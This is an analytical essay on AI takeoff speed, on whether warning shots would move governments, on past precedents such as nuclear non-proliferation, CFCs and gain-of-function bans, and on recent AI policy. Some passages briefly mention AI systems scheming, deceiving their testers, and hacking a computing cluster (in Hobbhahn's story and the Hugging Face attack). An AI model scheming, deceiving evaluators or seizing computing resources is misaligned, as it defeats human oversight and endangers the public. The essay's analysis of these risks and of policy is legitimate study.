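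A similar dispute concerns OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined how badly OpenAI's models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of training. This error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so a backlog of ordinary human research and unused computing power could explain most of the acceleration.

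Even a one-time doubling of the pace matters if it lasts. Suppose someone had expected a four-year takeoff at the old pace. At twice that pace, takeoff lasts two years and an adequate response yields 1.2 years of work, barely enough if D is one year. At 2.8 times the old pace, the same response yields less than 0.9 years of work, so the institutions fail.

Some moderates now expect very little time before superintelligence. Christiano told an interviewer in November that, if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano also thinks pressing ahead as fast as possible has a 50% chance of ending disastrously. He wants developers to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and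 alignment are ready. So his hopes depend on people choosing to slow takeoff down rather than on a naturally slow takeoff.

### Safety work by AI

The AIs that shorten T could also do safety research. To allow for this, multiply the left side of the condition by a, the factor by which AI speeds up safety work:

T × u × a ≥ D

Cotra's reasoning about Anthropic suggests roughly how large *a* might be. AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power. If each accounts for half of the progress, doubling the overall rate without extra computing power means tripling the rate of algorithmic progress, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate takes 3² = 9 times as much labor. Cotra's range is about four to nine times as much labor, which she raises to perhaps ten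 because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times.

Cotra didn't apply this model to safety, but doing so is useful. If AI multiplies safety researchers' labor by ten, and they depend on experiments to the same extent, their work goes about √10, or 3.2, times as fast. T halves because AI progress as a whole has doubled in speed. The amount of safety work done before the deadline therefore rises by about 60%, even if u stays the same. If AI multiplies safety labor by only four, that amount doesn't change, and below four it falls.

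AI labor might rescue a civilization with fairly weak institutions. One participant in the 2025 exchange thought it about 60% likely that AIs won't scheme against people until somewhat after they surpass top experts at nearly everything. The participant thought it about 35% likely both that this will happen and that people will successfully hand alignment research over to AIs with only modest effort.

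Hubinger supports using AIs this way but doesn't think it removes the need for human work. Developers have to align the AI researcher before they can trust its results, and they need to understand the hard problems well enough to assign them and judge the answers. He also warns that the AIs may need a while to solve these problems, and that companies in a race might not give them that long.

Companies also decide how much of the AI labor goes to safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The most detailed outside study of how AI speeds up a company's research therefore does not measure u.

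### Logical and causal independence

Takeoff speed and the institutional forecast are logically independent, since all four cases in the table are possible. But each can affect the other, so they are not causally independent. A slow takeoff gives people more evidence to act on, and if a government responds by imposing a pause, the takeoff slows further. Fierce competition can both shorten T and lower u.

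These connections can change a risk estimate substantially. Suppose three people each think a slow takeoff is 50% likely, an adequate response is 50% likely, and the outcome is good only if both happen. The first thinks speed and response are unrelated, and puts the chance of a good outcome at 25%. The second thinks a slow takeoff always brings an adequate response, and puts it at 50%. The third thinks gradual change makes people complacent and only a fast takeoff would shock them into acting, and puts it at zero. They agree on the overall odds of a slow takeoff and of an adequate response, but disagree about how institutions would respond to a slow takeoff.

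Matthew Barnett is closer to the second person because he expects gradual progress to get governments to act. Recent events give him some support, although they involve companies rather than governments and took place during rapid progress. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's data on prediction error and proposed that each developer adopt limits on it. A developer would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. Within weeks, Kaplan (2026) published the same kind of data for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He said he was eager to work on shared measures, though he saw drawbacks in basing a limit on this one.

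This is only a proposal, and companies can misread the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If developers did keep to limits like Pachocki's, T would depend on how quickly they learned to monitor their models, and a hard alignment problem would delay the next model rather than leave them unprepared.

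## Whether a disaster would make governments act

People who think governments are neglecting AI risk often hope that a warning shot would make them act. A warning shot is a visible AI failure or near miss that shows the danger without being the final catastrophe. If warning shots do make governments act, what governments do today is weak evidence about what they will do once the danger is obvious. *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (Soares, 2022) argues that warning shots mostly wouldn't have this effect, based on what governments did after COVID-19.

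### Soares's argument from COVID-19

In early 2021 Soares was urging people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, to get governments to handle biological risks sensibly. He considered this a practice run for AI. The obvious target was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread, in order to study it. An accident in such a lab could start a pandemic. By October 2022 he thought governments had failed the test, and he reasoned roughly as follows:

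1. COVID-19 was a warning shot for engineered pandemics. It killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars.
2. Banning gain-of-function research is far easier than restraining AI. Governments often pay for the research themselves, and hardly anyone makes money from it. AI companies expect enormous profits, and the case for an AI catastrophe is more abstract.
3. Governments had not banned the research, and the US was still funding some of it.
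4. Governments that fail at the easier task after a warning will also fail at the harder one after a warning.
5. So a warning shot would not produce an adequate response to AI.

Soares had some sympathy for the reply that the people giving governments good advice about pandemics were young and would have more influence in 20 years. But he asked why anyone should expect such advisers to be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021. The reply looks weaker now that even some moderates think superintelligence could arrive within a year or two, because few advisers will gain much influence that quickly.

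### Whether COVID-19 was a warning about laboratories

COVID-19 may not have been a warning about gain-of-function research. DiEuliis and Giordano (2022), in *The Need for Modernization of Biosecurity in the Post-COVID World*, found some support for both a natural jump from animals and a laboratory accident, and noted that US intelligence agencies had not settled the question. An official who believed the virus jumped naturally from animals had no special reason to ban laboratory work in response.

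The pseudonymous blogger lc is more hopeful that a disaster would make governments act (*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, 2022). The 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant has not been conclusively linked to any deaths, but according to lc it led to rules so strict that new American reactors became uneconomical. COVID-19 killed millions, yet no industry faced similar restrictions. lc's explanation is that people saw the pandemic as a natural disaster and the meltdown as somebody's fault. If an AI from Google or Facebook killed millions of people, lc argues, politicians would compete to condemn the company.

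This is a good objection to using COVID-19 as the only example, though lc overstates the accident's effect. US utilities had already sharply cut reactor orders in the mid-1970s, as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed, and dozens of reactors under construction in 1979 later went into service. One reply to lc also pointed out that the rules applied to civilian power but not to nuclear weapons. The equivalent for AI might be a ban on selling powerful chips to the public while the leading laboratories continue their work.

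Preparing for the next pandemic is a fairer test than banning gain-of-function research, because preparation would help whatever the origin of COVID-19. Governments have done badly at this too. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) puts the pandemic's toll at 15 to 35 million extra deaths. It concludes that society has done surprisingly little to adopt measures that could limit another one, such as stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring wastewater and cleaning indoor air. In the US, Congress dropped about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's main spending plan. So even if Soares gave up the claim that COVID-19 was a warning about laboratories, the poor preparation since then would still be a discouraging example.

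### How much one failure shows

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who then worked at OpenAI, thought the only viable counterargument was that governments are large and inconsistent, and can do one task competently while failing at an easier one. COVID-19 is a single case. He suggested that this counterargument left perhaps a 10% hope that governments would behave sanely on AI.

Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose that before the pandemic you gave a 30% chance that governments would respond adequately to an AI warning shot. Suppose that governments of that kind would still have failed on gain-of-function research half the time, because they are so uneven, and that worse governments would have failed 90% of the time. Once you see the failure, your 30% should fall to

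(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 19%.

That is a modest change, but if you think governments able to handle AI would have failed at such an easy task only 5% of the time, your estimate should fall to about 2%. Soares and Kokotajlo could agree on what happened during the pandemic and still draw very different conclusions, because they disagree about how consistent governments are.

A commenter called Mau argued that governments had already managed a harder task than banning gain-of-function research, which was keeping the spread of nuclear weapons very slow. Without intervention, many countries would have had strong reasons to acquire the weapons and far weaker reasons to do the research. Lawrence Chan, another commenter, agreed that slowing the spread was probably harder but thought the circumstances were unusually favorable. The US and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries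 from getting the bomb, and many of those countries depended on one of them for protection. Mau replied that a clear AI disaster might give the US and China a similar incentive.

### Warning shots for companies

Several readers thought Soares was wrong to focus on how governments would respond. Hubinger mainly hoped that a warning shot would change the behavior of AI companies that already worried about the risk, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Shah expected it to bring more people into alignment research and to help the researchers inside companies get particular safety techniques adopted. He agreed that no warning shot would substitute for a technical solution.

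The COVID-19 example is at most weak evidence against this, because a company can adopt a monitoring technique without a vote in Congress, and the technique may not cost much. It is less clear whether the company would also give up a lead over its competitors.

In 2022, two of the readers, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, gave very different estimates of the chance that a warning shot would help. They later worked on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and Alexander. Larsen thought a warning shot was less than 10% likely. If one came, he gave an 80% chance that developers would put more resources into alignment and become more cautious and, if they did, a 70% chance that this would be enough, which makes 56% overall. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they were writing, offered to bet against the 80% estimate.

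Lifland estimated how likely warning shots were to save a world otherwise headed for catastrophe. He gave a 75% chance of at least one warning shot, and multiplied this by a 50% chance that people working on alignment would have a good plan ready, a 35% chance that they would have the influence to carry it out, and a 5% chance that the plan would prevent the catastrophe. This gives a 0.66% chance that warning shots save such a world, or about 0.9% if at least one occurs.

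The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Larsen's 56% includes worlds that would have survived anyway. Even so, most of the gap comes from the last step, where Larsen has 70% and Lifland 5%. Larsen said this number depended mainly on how hard alignment is, so a large part of the dispute about warning shots is about the technical problem. Only Habryka's objection was directly about how institutions behave.

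### What happened to gain-of-function research

The US government put some limits on gain-of-function research without a pandemic prompting it to, then relaxed them a few years before COVID-19. According to the magazine Reason (2025), the Obama administration paused funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in 2014, and in 2017 the government replaced the pause with a framework for reviewing projects.

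A stricter oversight policy written in 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The office missed that deadline by more than ten months.

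The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July and is much stricter than the old rules. It forbids federal agencies to fund research that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or bringing back an extinct one. An independent board must first review any project that might fall under the ban. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from getting more for up to five years.

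Agencies have carried out the order only in part. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began suspending projects in 2025. Forty of them remain on hold, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Under the July policy, the review board is due by 18 October, guidance to universities by 17 November, and the universities' own review panels by mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the new system is running. The ban does not cover privately funded research, and according to the policy, stopping all such work in the US would take new legislation.

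The ban may also be badly aimed. About half of the 40 suspended projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an unlikely source of the next pandemic. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, told the original publisher of Huxiu's article that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology objected that it would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that in October the NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases but forbade it to look for new viruses in wildlife, which researchers considered at odds with the network's purpose.

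Soares's third premise was true when he wrote it but is now partly false. The world's largest public funder of biomedical research now opposes research that he thought governments could not even stop funding. His more general claim, that a warning shot would not produce an adequate response, holds up better. The order came five years after the pandemic began, and the policy came more than six years after. A five-year delay would be longer than Alexander's entire median takeoff. The US ban also doesn't bind other countries, though the policy encourages them to stop.

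It is hard to know how much the pandemic contributed to any of this. Worries about laboratory accidents are decades old, and COVID-19 intensified them, but a change of president also came between the warning and the order. Perhaps a disaster mainly makes a policy possible, and someone who wants it must then win power. In that case a warning shot could still help a great deal, but nobody could count on it to work by a particular date.

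### Five precedents

Kokotajlo asked for the best examples of governments behaving sanely on problems that resemble AI. He suggested the Y2K bug and the ban on biological weapons, and Chan added nuclear non-proliferation, chemical weapons and CFCs, which were damaging the ozone layer. These cases can usefully be compared with AI by how valuable the thing was to whoever had to give it up, how much a substitute cost, and how easily others could check compliance.

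| | Value | Cost of a substitute | Verification | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | High, unless an ally offers protection | Fairly good, with inspections | Slow spread, but existing owners kept theirs |
| Chemical weapons | Low for major powers | Low, since they had other weapons | Fairly good, with inspections | Declared stockpiles destroyed, some later use |
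| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Low for nuclear powers | Poor | Near-universal ban, with massive Soviet cheating |
| CFCs | Moderate | Moderate at first, then low | Good | Almost complete phase-out |
| Y2K bug | None | High repair bill | Good for each owner | Repairs finished largely on time |
| Frontier AI | Very high | High, perhaps no substitute | Better for chips than for algorithms | Undecided |

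In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Sixty years later, nine did. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted international inspections. The inspections had gaps, and Iraq ran a secret weapons program in the 1980s while a member of the treaty. Pressure from allies also mattered, as when the US pushed South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on its protection, to abandon their programs in the 1970s. This supports Chan's explanation, since the superpowers were mostly restraining other countries. They were much worse at restraining themselves, and the world's stockpile reached roughly 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. A US-China agreement on AI would require the two leading countries to restrain themselves.

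*Warning shots* (2026), a post arguing that nobody should need a disaster to act, draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one, and after the war both superpowers at least said they wanted complete disarmament. The post also makes Sinick's point that leaders would be among the victims, so they should take the danger as seriously as a possible war. They might well do so, but Roosevelt responded to the prospect of the bomb by building it, in large part because he feared a rival.

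Armies used chemical weapons on a huge scale in the First World War without breaking the stalemate in the trenches. A 1925 agreement, the Geneva Protocol, banned their use in war but let countries keep them, and Iraq used them extensively in the 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned possession and required inspections. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. Syria used chemical weapons even after joining, but the major powers gave up their arsenals.

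The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons, but as DiEuliis and Giordano point out, it gave nobody the power to investigate violations. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The leak should have been a clear warning, but a government that wants to keep a dangerous program can hide its accidents as well as the program itself. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

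CFCs are the best example of international restraint on something useful. People used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would destroy ozone, and the US banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which they soon strengthened into a full phase-out. Cheating is hard to hide because CFCs stay in the air for decades. When emissions of one CFC rose unexpectedly in the 2010s, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

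The Y2K bug resembles AI least. Many old programs stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that Americans would spend about $100 billion on the problem. But everyone knew the exact deadline, nobody profited from the bug, and a bank that repaired its own computers got most of the benefit itself. Countries that spent much less also had few failures, so people still argue about how much of the work was necessary. Y2K shows that institutions can prepare for a disaster that hasn't happened yet, but it provides little evidence about whether they can stop something they want.

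### Whether things are easy to ban when nobody wants them

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, recalled the futurist Anders Sandberg summing up his research on bans as "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them", with chemical weapons, CFCs and human cloning as examples. We have only Sotala's memory of Sandberg's summary, but the claim is plausible and fits much of the table.

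The claim can easily become circular, because if a ban works, you can always say afterward that nobody really wanted the thing. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, many uses of CFCs had no good substitute on sale, even though CFCs look easy to replace now. Chemical companies had resisted regulation for years, and they developed replacements partly because the coming limits guaranteed a market for them. So a restriction can make substitutes cheaper, and you can't always tell from their cost beforehand whether a ban will work.

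Gain-of-function research shows that weak demand for a technology makes a ban possible but doesn't motivate anyone to pass it. Soares thought the research had little behind it except a handful of researchers who found it interesting. That was unfair, since DiEuliis and Giordano considered it a critical tool for preparing for pandemics. But far fewer people want it than want AI, and the US still didn't turn against it until five years after the pandemic began.

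Nuclear weapons are a counterexample in the other direction, because many governments wanted them and went without. The claim would be more accurate if it distinguished those who want a thing from those with the power to keep it. Restraint worked when powerful countries gained from it or lost little, and failed when they would have had to give up something they valued.

This makes restraint of AI look less likely. Chan thought AI research was far more useful than many of the military technologies that governments had failed to ban, and it makes money, while weapons cost money to maintain. Of the five precedents, only nuclear weapons were as valuable to their owners as AI, and governments restrained them only partially.

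Whether partial restraint is enough depends on the technical problem. Humanity has so far survived with nine nuclear powers because a country can own nuclear weapons without using them. If Soares is right that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, an agreement that let nine countries build one would be worthless. But some moderates believe that safety mostly needs a few more years of work, and in that case an imperfect agreement that slowed everyone down could be very valuable.

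### Seatbelts and COVID-19

Another reader, Michael Townsend, suggested that people stop looking for the closest comparison to AI and ask what makes governments competent in general. This is useful because a general explanation has to account for both the pandemic response, which some people attribute to government incompetence, and seatbelt laws, which others cite as proof that regulation works.

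Seat belt rules eventually succeeded in the United States, but they took more than 15 years and met serious resistance as soon as they annoyed voters. Road accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year in the late 1960s, and the federal government required belts in new cars from 1968, although there had been no single disaster. The government then required 1974 models to stay off until people in the front seats buckled up. Drivers were furious, and Congress ended the requirement within about a year. New York became the first state to require adults to wear belts in 1984.

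Still, conditions favored seat belt laws. Belts already existed and cost little. Researchers could count the lives they saved, so each year of delay produced more evidence, and a state could copy a law that had worked in a neighboring state. Pandemic prevention has few of these advantages. The spending comes years before any benefit, and if it succeeds, nobody can identify the people it saved. The response to Covid-19 also included one great success, the development of vaccines in less than a year, but in that case governments were paying companies to make something that almost everyone wanted immediately.

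This suggests the rough theory that governments act well when they can see what caused the harm, a workable measure is ready, and nobody powerful loses much by it. The theory explains seatbelts, vaccines and CFCs fairly well. It also explains the neglect of pandemic preparedness, if the powerful who lose include legislators who would rather spend the money on something else. It does less well with nuclear non-proliferation, unless you add that a great power can impose the losses on others. The theory deserves only modest trust because it was fitted to half a dozen famous cases.

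Applied to AI, it predicts that governments' response would depend heavily on the kind of disaster. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* makes a similar point by grading possible disasters on whether people would blame AI and whether that blame would turn them against further development. An AI-designed pandemic scores low on both, because investigators might never learn that an AI had helped, and governments would probably want more AI to develop treatments. A cyberattack on a power grid would be easier to trace, but AI companies could argue that defenders need better models too. Anthropic made this argument after disrupting a 2025 cyberattack that had used its own model.

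An AI that killed many people while plainly acting against its developer's wishes would be a much better warning. Even then, governments would find it easiest to adopt limited safety measures, such as mandatory tests, incident reports or a ban on the particular product. Governments have passed some AI laws since 2023 without a disaster of this size, so tougher rules after one seem likely. A halt to frontier development would be harder to achieve, because it would take something very valuable from the companies and countries best able to resist. One reply to lc went further and argued that a warning shot would turn failure into success only if civilization was already very close to succeeding.

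## Whether governments act before a disaster

Governments sometimes act on a warning alone. The United States banned most CFC sprays seven years before anyone reported a hole in the ozone layer. If governments did the same for AI, their response to catastrophes would matter much less. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that people who were waiting for a clear sign of danger from AI would never get one. Others think that people who worry about AI underrate how strongly the public and politicians react to a threat they can see. Three years of laws, orders and speeches now provide a test of both views.

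### The missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) draws on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. Five of the eight groups of three students did nothing, even after the smoke made them cough. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reacted only 10% of the time.

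Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky. Each student tries to appear calm while checking how the others are reacting, sees calm faces, and stays put. A fire alarm gets people to leave by creating common knowledge, meaning everyone knows about the fire and knows that everyone else knows. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. People still leave when one sounds, because nobody will think them foolish.

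He predicted that nothing would play this role for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. He thought people could dispute every sign that AGI was close until someone had one running. Even inventors often can't tell how close they are to succeeding. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

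Yudkowsky also doubted that the experts who called AGI distant were relying on a real forecast. At one conference he asked a panel of them to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two tentatively answered. He also cited a survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance within 44 years for tasks and 121 years for occupations, although the two questions are nearly the same.

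The essay also proposes a "law of continued failure". An institution that badly mishandles a problem won't handle it well after the next warning, because an institution that could do that would have avoided the mistake. Soares's argument from COVID-19 relies on the same idea.

Some of Yudkowsky's predictions have not held up. He expected that, almost until the end, the heads of major AI research groups would be writing articles about how foolish it was to worry, and that people who acted on the danger would fear looking foolish until the very end. But in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story. Joe Borelli, a former New York City politician, wrote in the Washington Examiner's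 *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026) that by late August 1,370 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement that AI might advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. Voicing such worries has become much safer since Yudkowsky made his predictions, without any single event serving as the alarm.

He was right that people would keep arguing about whether AI is dangerous. Two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called the danger a hoax, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed that there was too much alarm. But governments don't necessarily need common knowledge of a danger to act. A worried president can sign an order while half the country thinks the worry is silly, so in this respect he is more like the student who was alone in the room.

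### Sleepwalk bias

A year before Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Stefan Schubert described the opposite error, which he called sleepwalk bias. People who predict disasters, he argued, often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid them. His examples included Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do too little to prevent a revolution, and predictions about the Y2K bug and the world running out of resources.

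He suggested two causes. It is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will respond to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. "AI will kill us" might mean that this is likely, all things considered, or only that it will happen unless somebody acts. A person who means the second has not said whether somebody will act, so the remark doesn't show that they expect institutions to do badly. Soares's "more than 50%", by contrast, includes a forecast of what governments will do.

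Schubert's readers objected that he had picked examples where things turned out well. People also foresaw the Second World War, the collapse of major fisheries and climate change, but did not prevent them. One reader doubted that the peaceful end of the Cold War counted as a disaster avoided through foresight, since it surprised nearly everyone. Measuring the bias would require a representative sample of past warnings, which nobody in the discussion had. Even that sample would not include extinction, because nobody would be around to record it.

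Schubert claimed only that the bias is one reason to be somewhat less worried. He thought sleepwalking was more likely when people can't see a disaster coming in time or can't do much about it once they do. The public can see AI improving, which makes sleepwalking less likely, but any one company or country would find it hard to hold back while its rivals continue.

### Barnett's case that regulation is the default

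In late 2023 Matthew Barnett made a similar case about AI in particular. He argued that many stories about AI catastrophe assume the public and governments will notice the danger too late or do little about it. For example, in a 2022 story by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, a medical AI hacks a large computing cluster and starts contacting strangers on the internet, and people forget about it as quickly as they would an oil spill. Schubert found this implausible, because oil spills are familiar, whereas AI is new, poorly understood and more powerful every year.

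Barnett thought the assumption had made sense under an older picture of AI. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky had described a small team building "a brain in a box in a basement", an AI that learns to reprogram itself and then improves explosively. Governments would have no reason to regulate such a project, because it would have no visible effects until just before the disaster. By 2023, Barnett thought this picture was very unlikely, since companies were selling AI to the public and visibly improving it.

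President Biden had also already signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had organized an international summit on the subject, and Congress had held hearings. Leading AI scientists had signed a statement that mentioned extinction, and other people had signed a letter calling for a pause. All of this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy. Barnett thought impressive new language models had prompted most of it, with little help from campaigners. If nearly harmless AI got this much attention, he reasoned, more dangerous AI would get more, and regulation would become stricter and broader as people grew more afraid of losing control.

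He gave three reasons to expect the rules to be sensible. People think ahead and often listen to informed experts. AI would improve continuously over years, so researchers could demonstrate failures and study them. And it is natural not to want AI to kill everyone.

Barnett then made a forecast about detecting deception, which some consider the hardest part. Oliver Habryka had told Barnett he didn't expect governments to adopt any tests that would still work on an AI trying to deceive its testers. Barnett gave a 60–90% probability that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety regulations with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Such rules might require developers to test a model in a simulated world, question it after altering its internal settings, or use a second AI as a lie detector. He didn't claim that any of these methods would be foolproof.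 If deception proved very hard to detect, he expected the evidence to accumulate and regulators to adapt.

Barnett was more worried that governments would act hastily on bad models of the risk. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Congress wanted to stop people from copying music and films illegally, so it banned them from bypassing digital locks, even where they had no intention of infringing copyright. Some critics think this discouraged research on cryptography around the world while doing little to reduce copying. Barnett therefore wanted people worried about AI to assume that some regulation would come anyway and to work on its quality.

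His argument is weakest where it extrapolates from 2023. It is easy to worry about a product when little money depends on it. As AI becomes more dangerous, it also becomes more valuable, so both the demand for rules and the resistance to them should grow. On the Monday after Amodei's essay, stocks slipped because investors feared that slower AI development would reduce demand for chips and data centers.

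His argument also does not distinguish between three things that a government might do. A government can pay attention, which means that people in power discuss the danger and take positions on it. It can act, by changing what developers must do or by building up its own ability to check them. And it can act adequately, which means reducing the risk as much as the problem requires. A government could pay attention without acting, or act without doing enough.

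### How much attention governments have paid

Attention fell in 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office and the organizers of the international summit that Britain had started gave much less prominence to safety. It rose sharply in 2026. The Hugging Face attack in July resembled Hobbhahn's story about the medical AI, and people did not forget it the way they forget an oil spill. Amodei was still citing it in September as a reason to slow down. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

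Schubert and Barnett have been mostly right about attention. Trump has returned to the subject repeatedly, though his position is hard to determine. On 13 September, Duster (2026) reported in *Trump warns against slowing down AI* that Trump opposed a slowdown but would accept some guardrails. The next day Trump wrote that AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

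Less than two weeks later, he had a late-night dinner with Amodei, according to *White House to convene Trump, Johnson and AI leaders Tuesday on safety* (2026). The White House meeting was scheduled for two days after the dinner. ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) reported beforehand that he still rejected any global attempt to regulate AI.

In November Trump told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails," and said he was open to working with Democrats on them. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that it was unclear how strong a safeguard he would accept. He didn't want rules that would leave the US far behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. But China has required security reviews of public chatbots since 2023, though these are largely about what the chatbots say.

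On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. News outlets disagree about the wording of his next sentence. He opposes "any form of robust regulation" in Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, but "any form of globalist regulation" in Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). The first version would rule out a strict American law, while the second is mainly about international rules. In both he goes on to reject anything that would "control and stifle" AI, so neither suggests that a strict law is coming. He doesn't object to every control, however. Days earlier, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), the US had moved to limit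 Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

Any one of these remarks is a poor basis for forecasting policy, since the next might contradict it. His concern about China is the most consistent part of them. It suggests that he might accept more limits at home if he believed China was bound by the same ones. But a president who thinks the danger is a hoax has little reason to seek a deal that would bind both countries.

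### What governments have required

Governments have also acted, though their rules are mostly about disclosure.

| Measure | Date | What it asks of developers | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | Report very large training runs and safety-test results | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | August 2024 | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and be able to shut a model down | The governor vetoed it |
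| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 | Assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents | Fines could start a year later |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Publish a safety plan, follow it and report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| Trump's executive order | June 2026 | Voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models | Officials finished the testing framework by August |
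| Commerce Department order to Anthropic | June 2026 | Suspend foreign access to two models | Both models went offline for over two weeks |

Biden's order was Barnett's leading example, and it lasted less than 15 months. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature. According to ABC News, Trump took more than 16 months to issue a fuller order of his own. The episode counts against the idea that rules only get stricter as AI improves, because federal oversight shrank during a period when AI improved a great deal.

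States filled part of the gap. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to discourage states from regulating AI for ten years. Two months later California's governor signed SB 53, which applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law protects employees who report dangers and requires developers to tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

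The European Union passed the broadest AI law, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. This was a retreat, though those rules have little to do with loss of control. The Commission did not propose changing the dates for the most powerful general-purpose models, and the official code of practice for these models names loss of control as a risk that developers should assess.

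Trump's order of June 2026 is good evidence for Barnett, because a warning rather than a disaster prompted it. In April Anthropic had strictly limited the release of its Mythos model, which was very good at finding security flaws in software. According to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026), worries about Mythos led to the order, under which companies can let the government examine their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The order is also modest evidence against Yudkowsky's law of continued failure, since the administration had preferred to leave AI companies alone and the same officials reversed that policy within about two years of adopting it.

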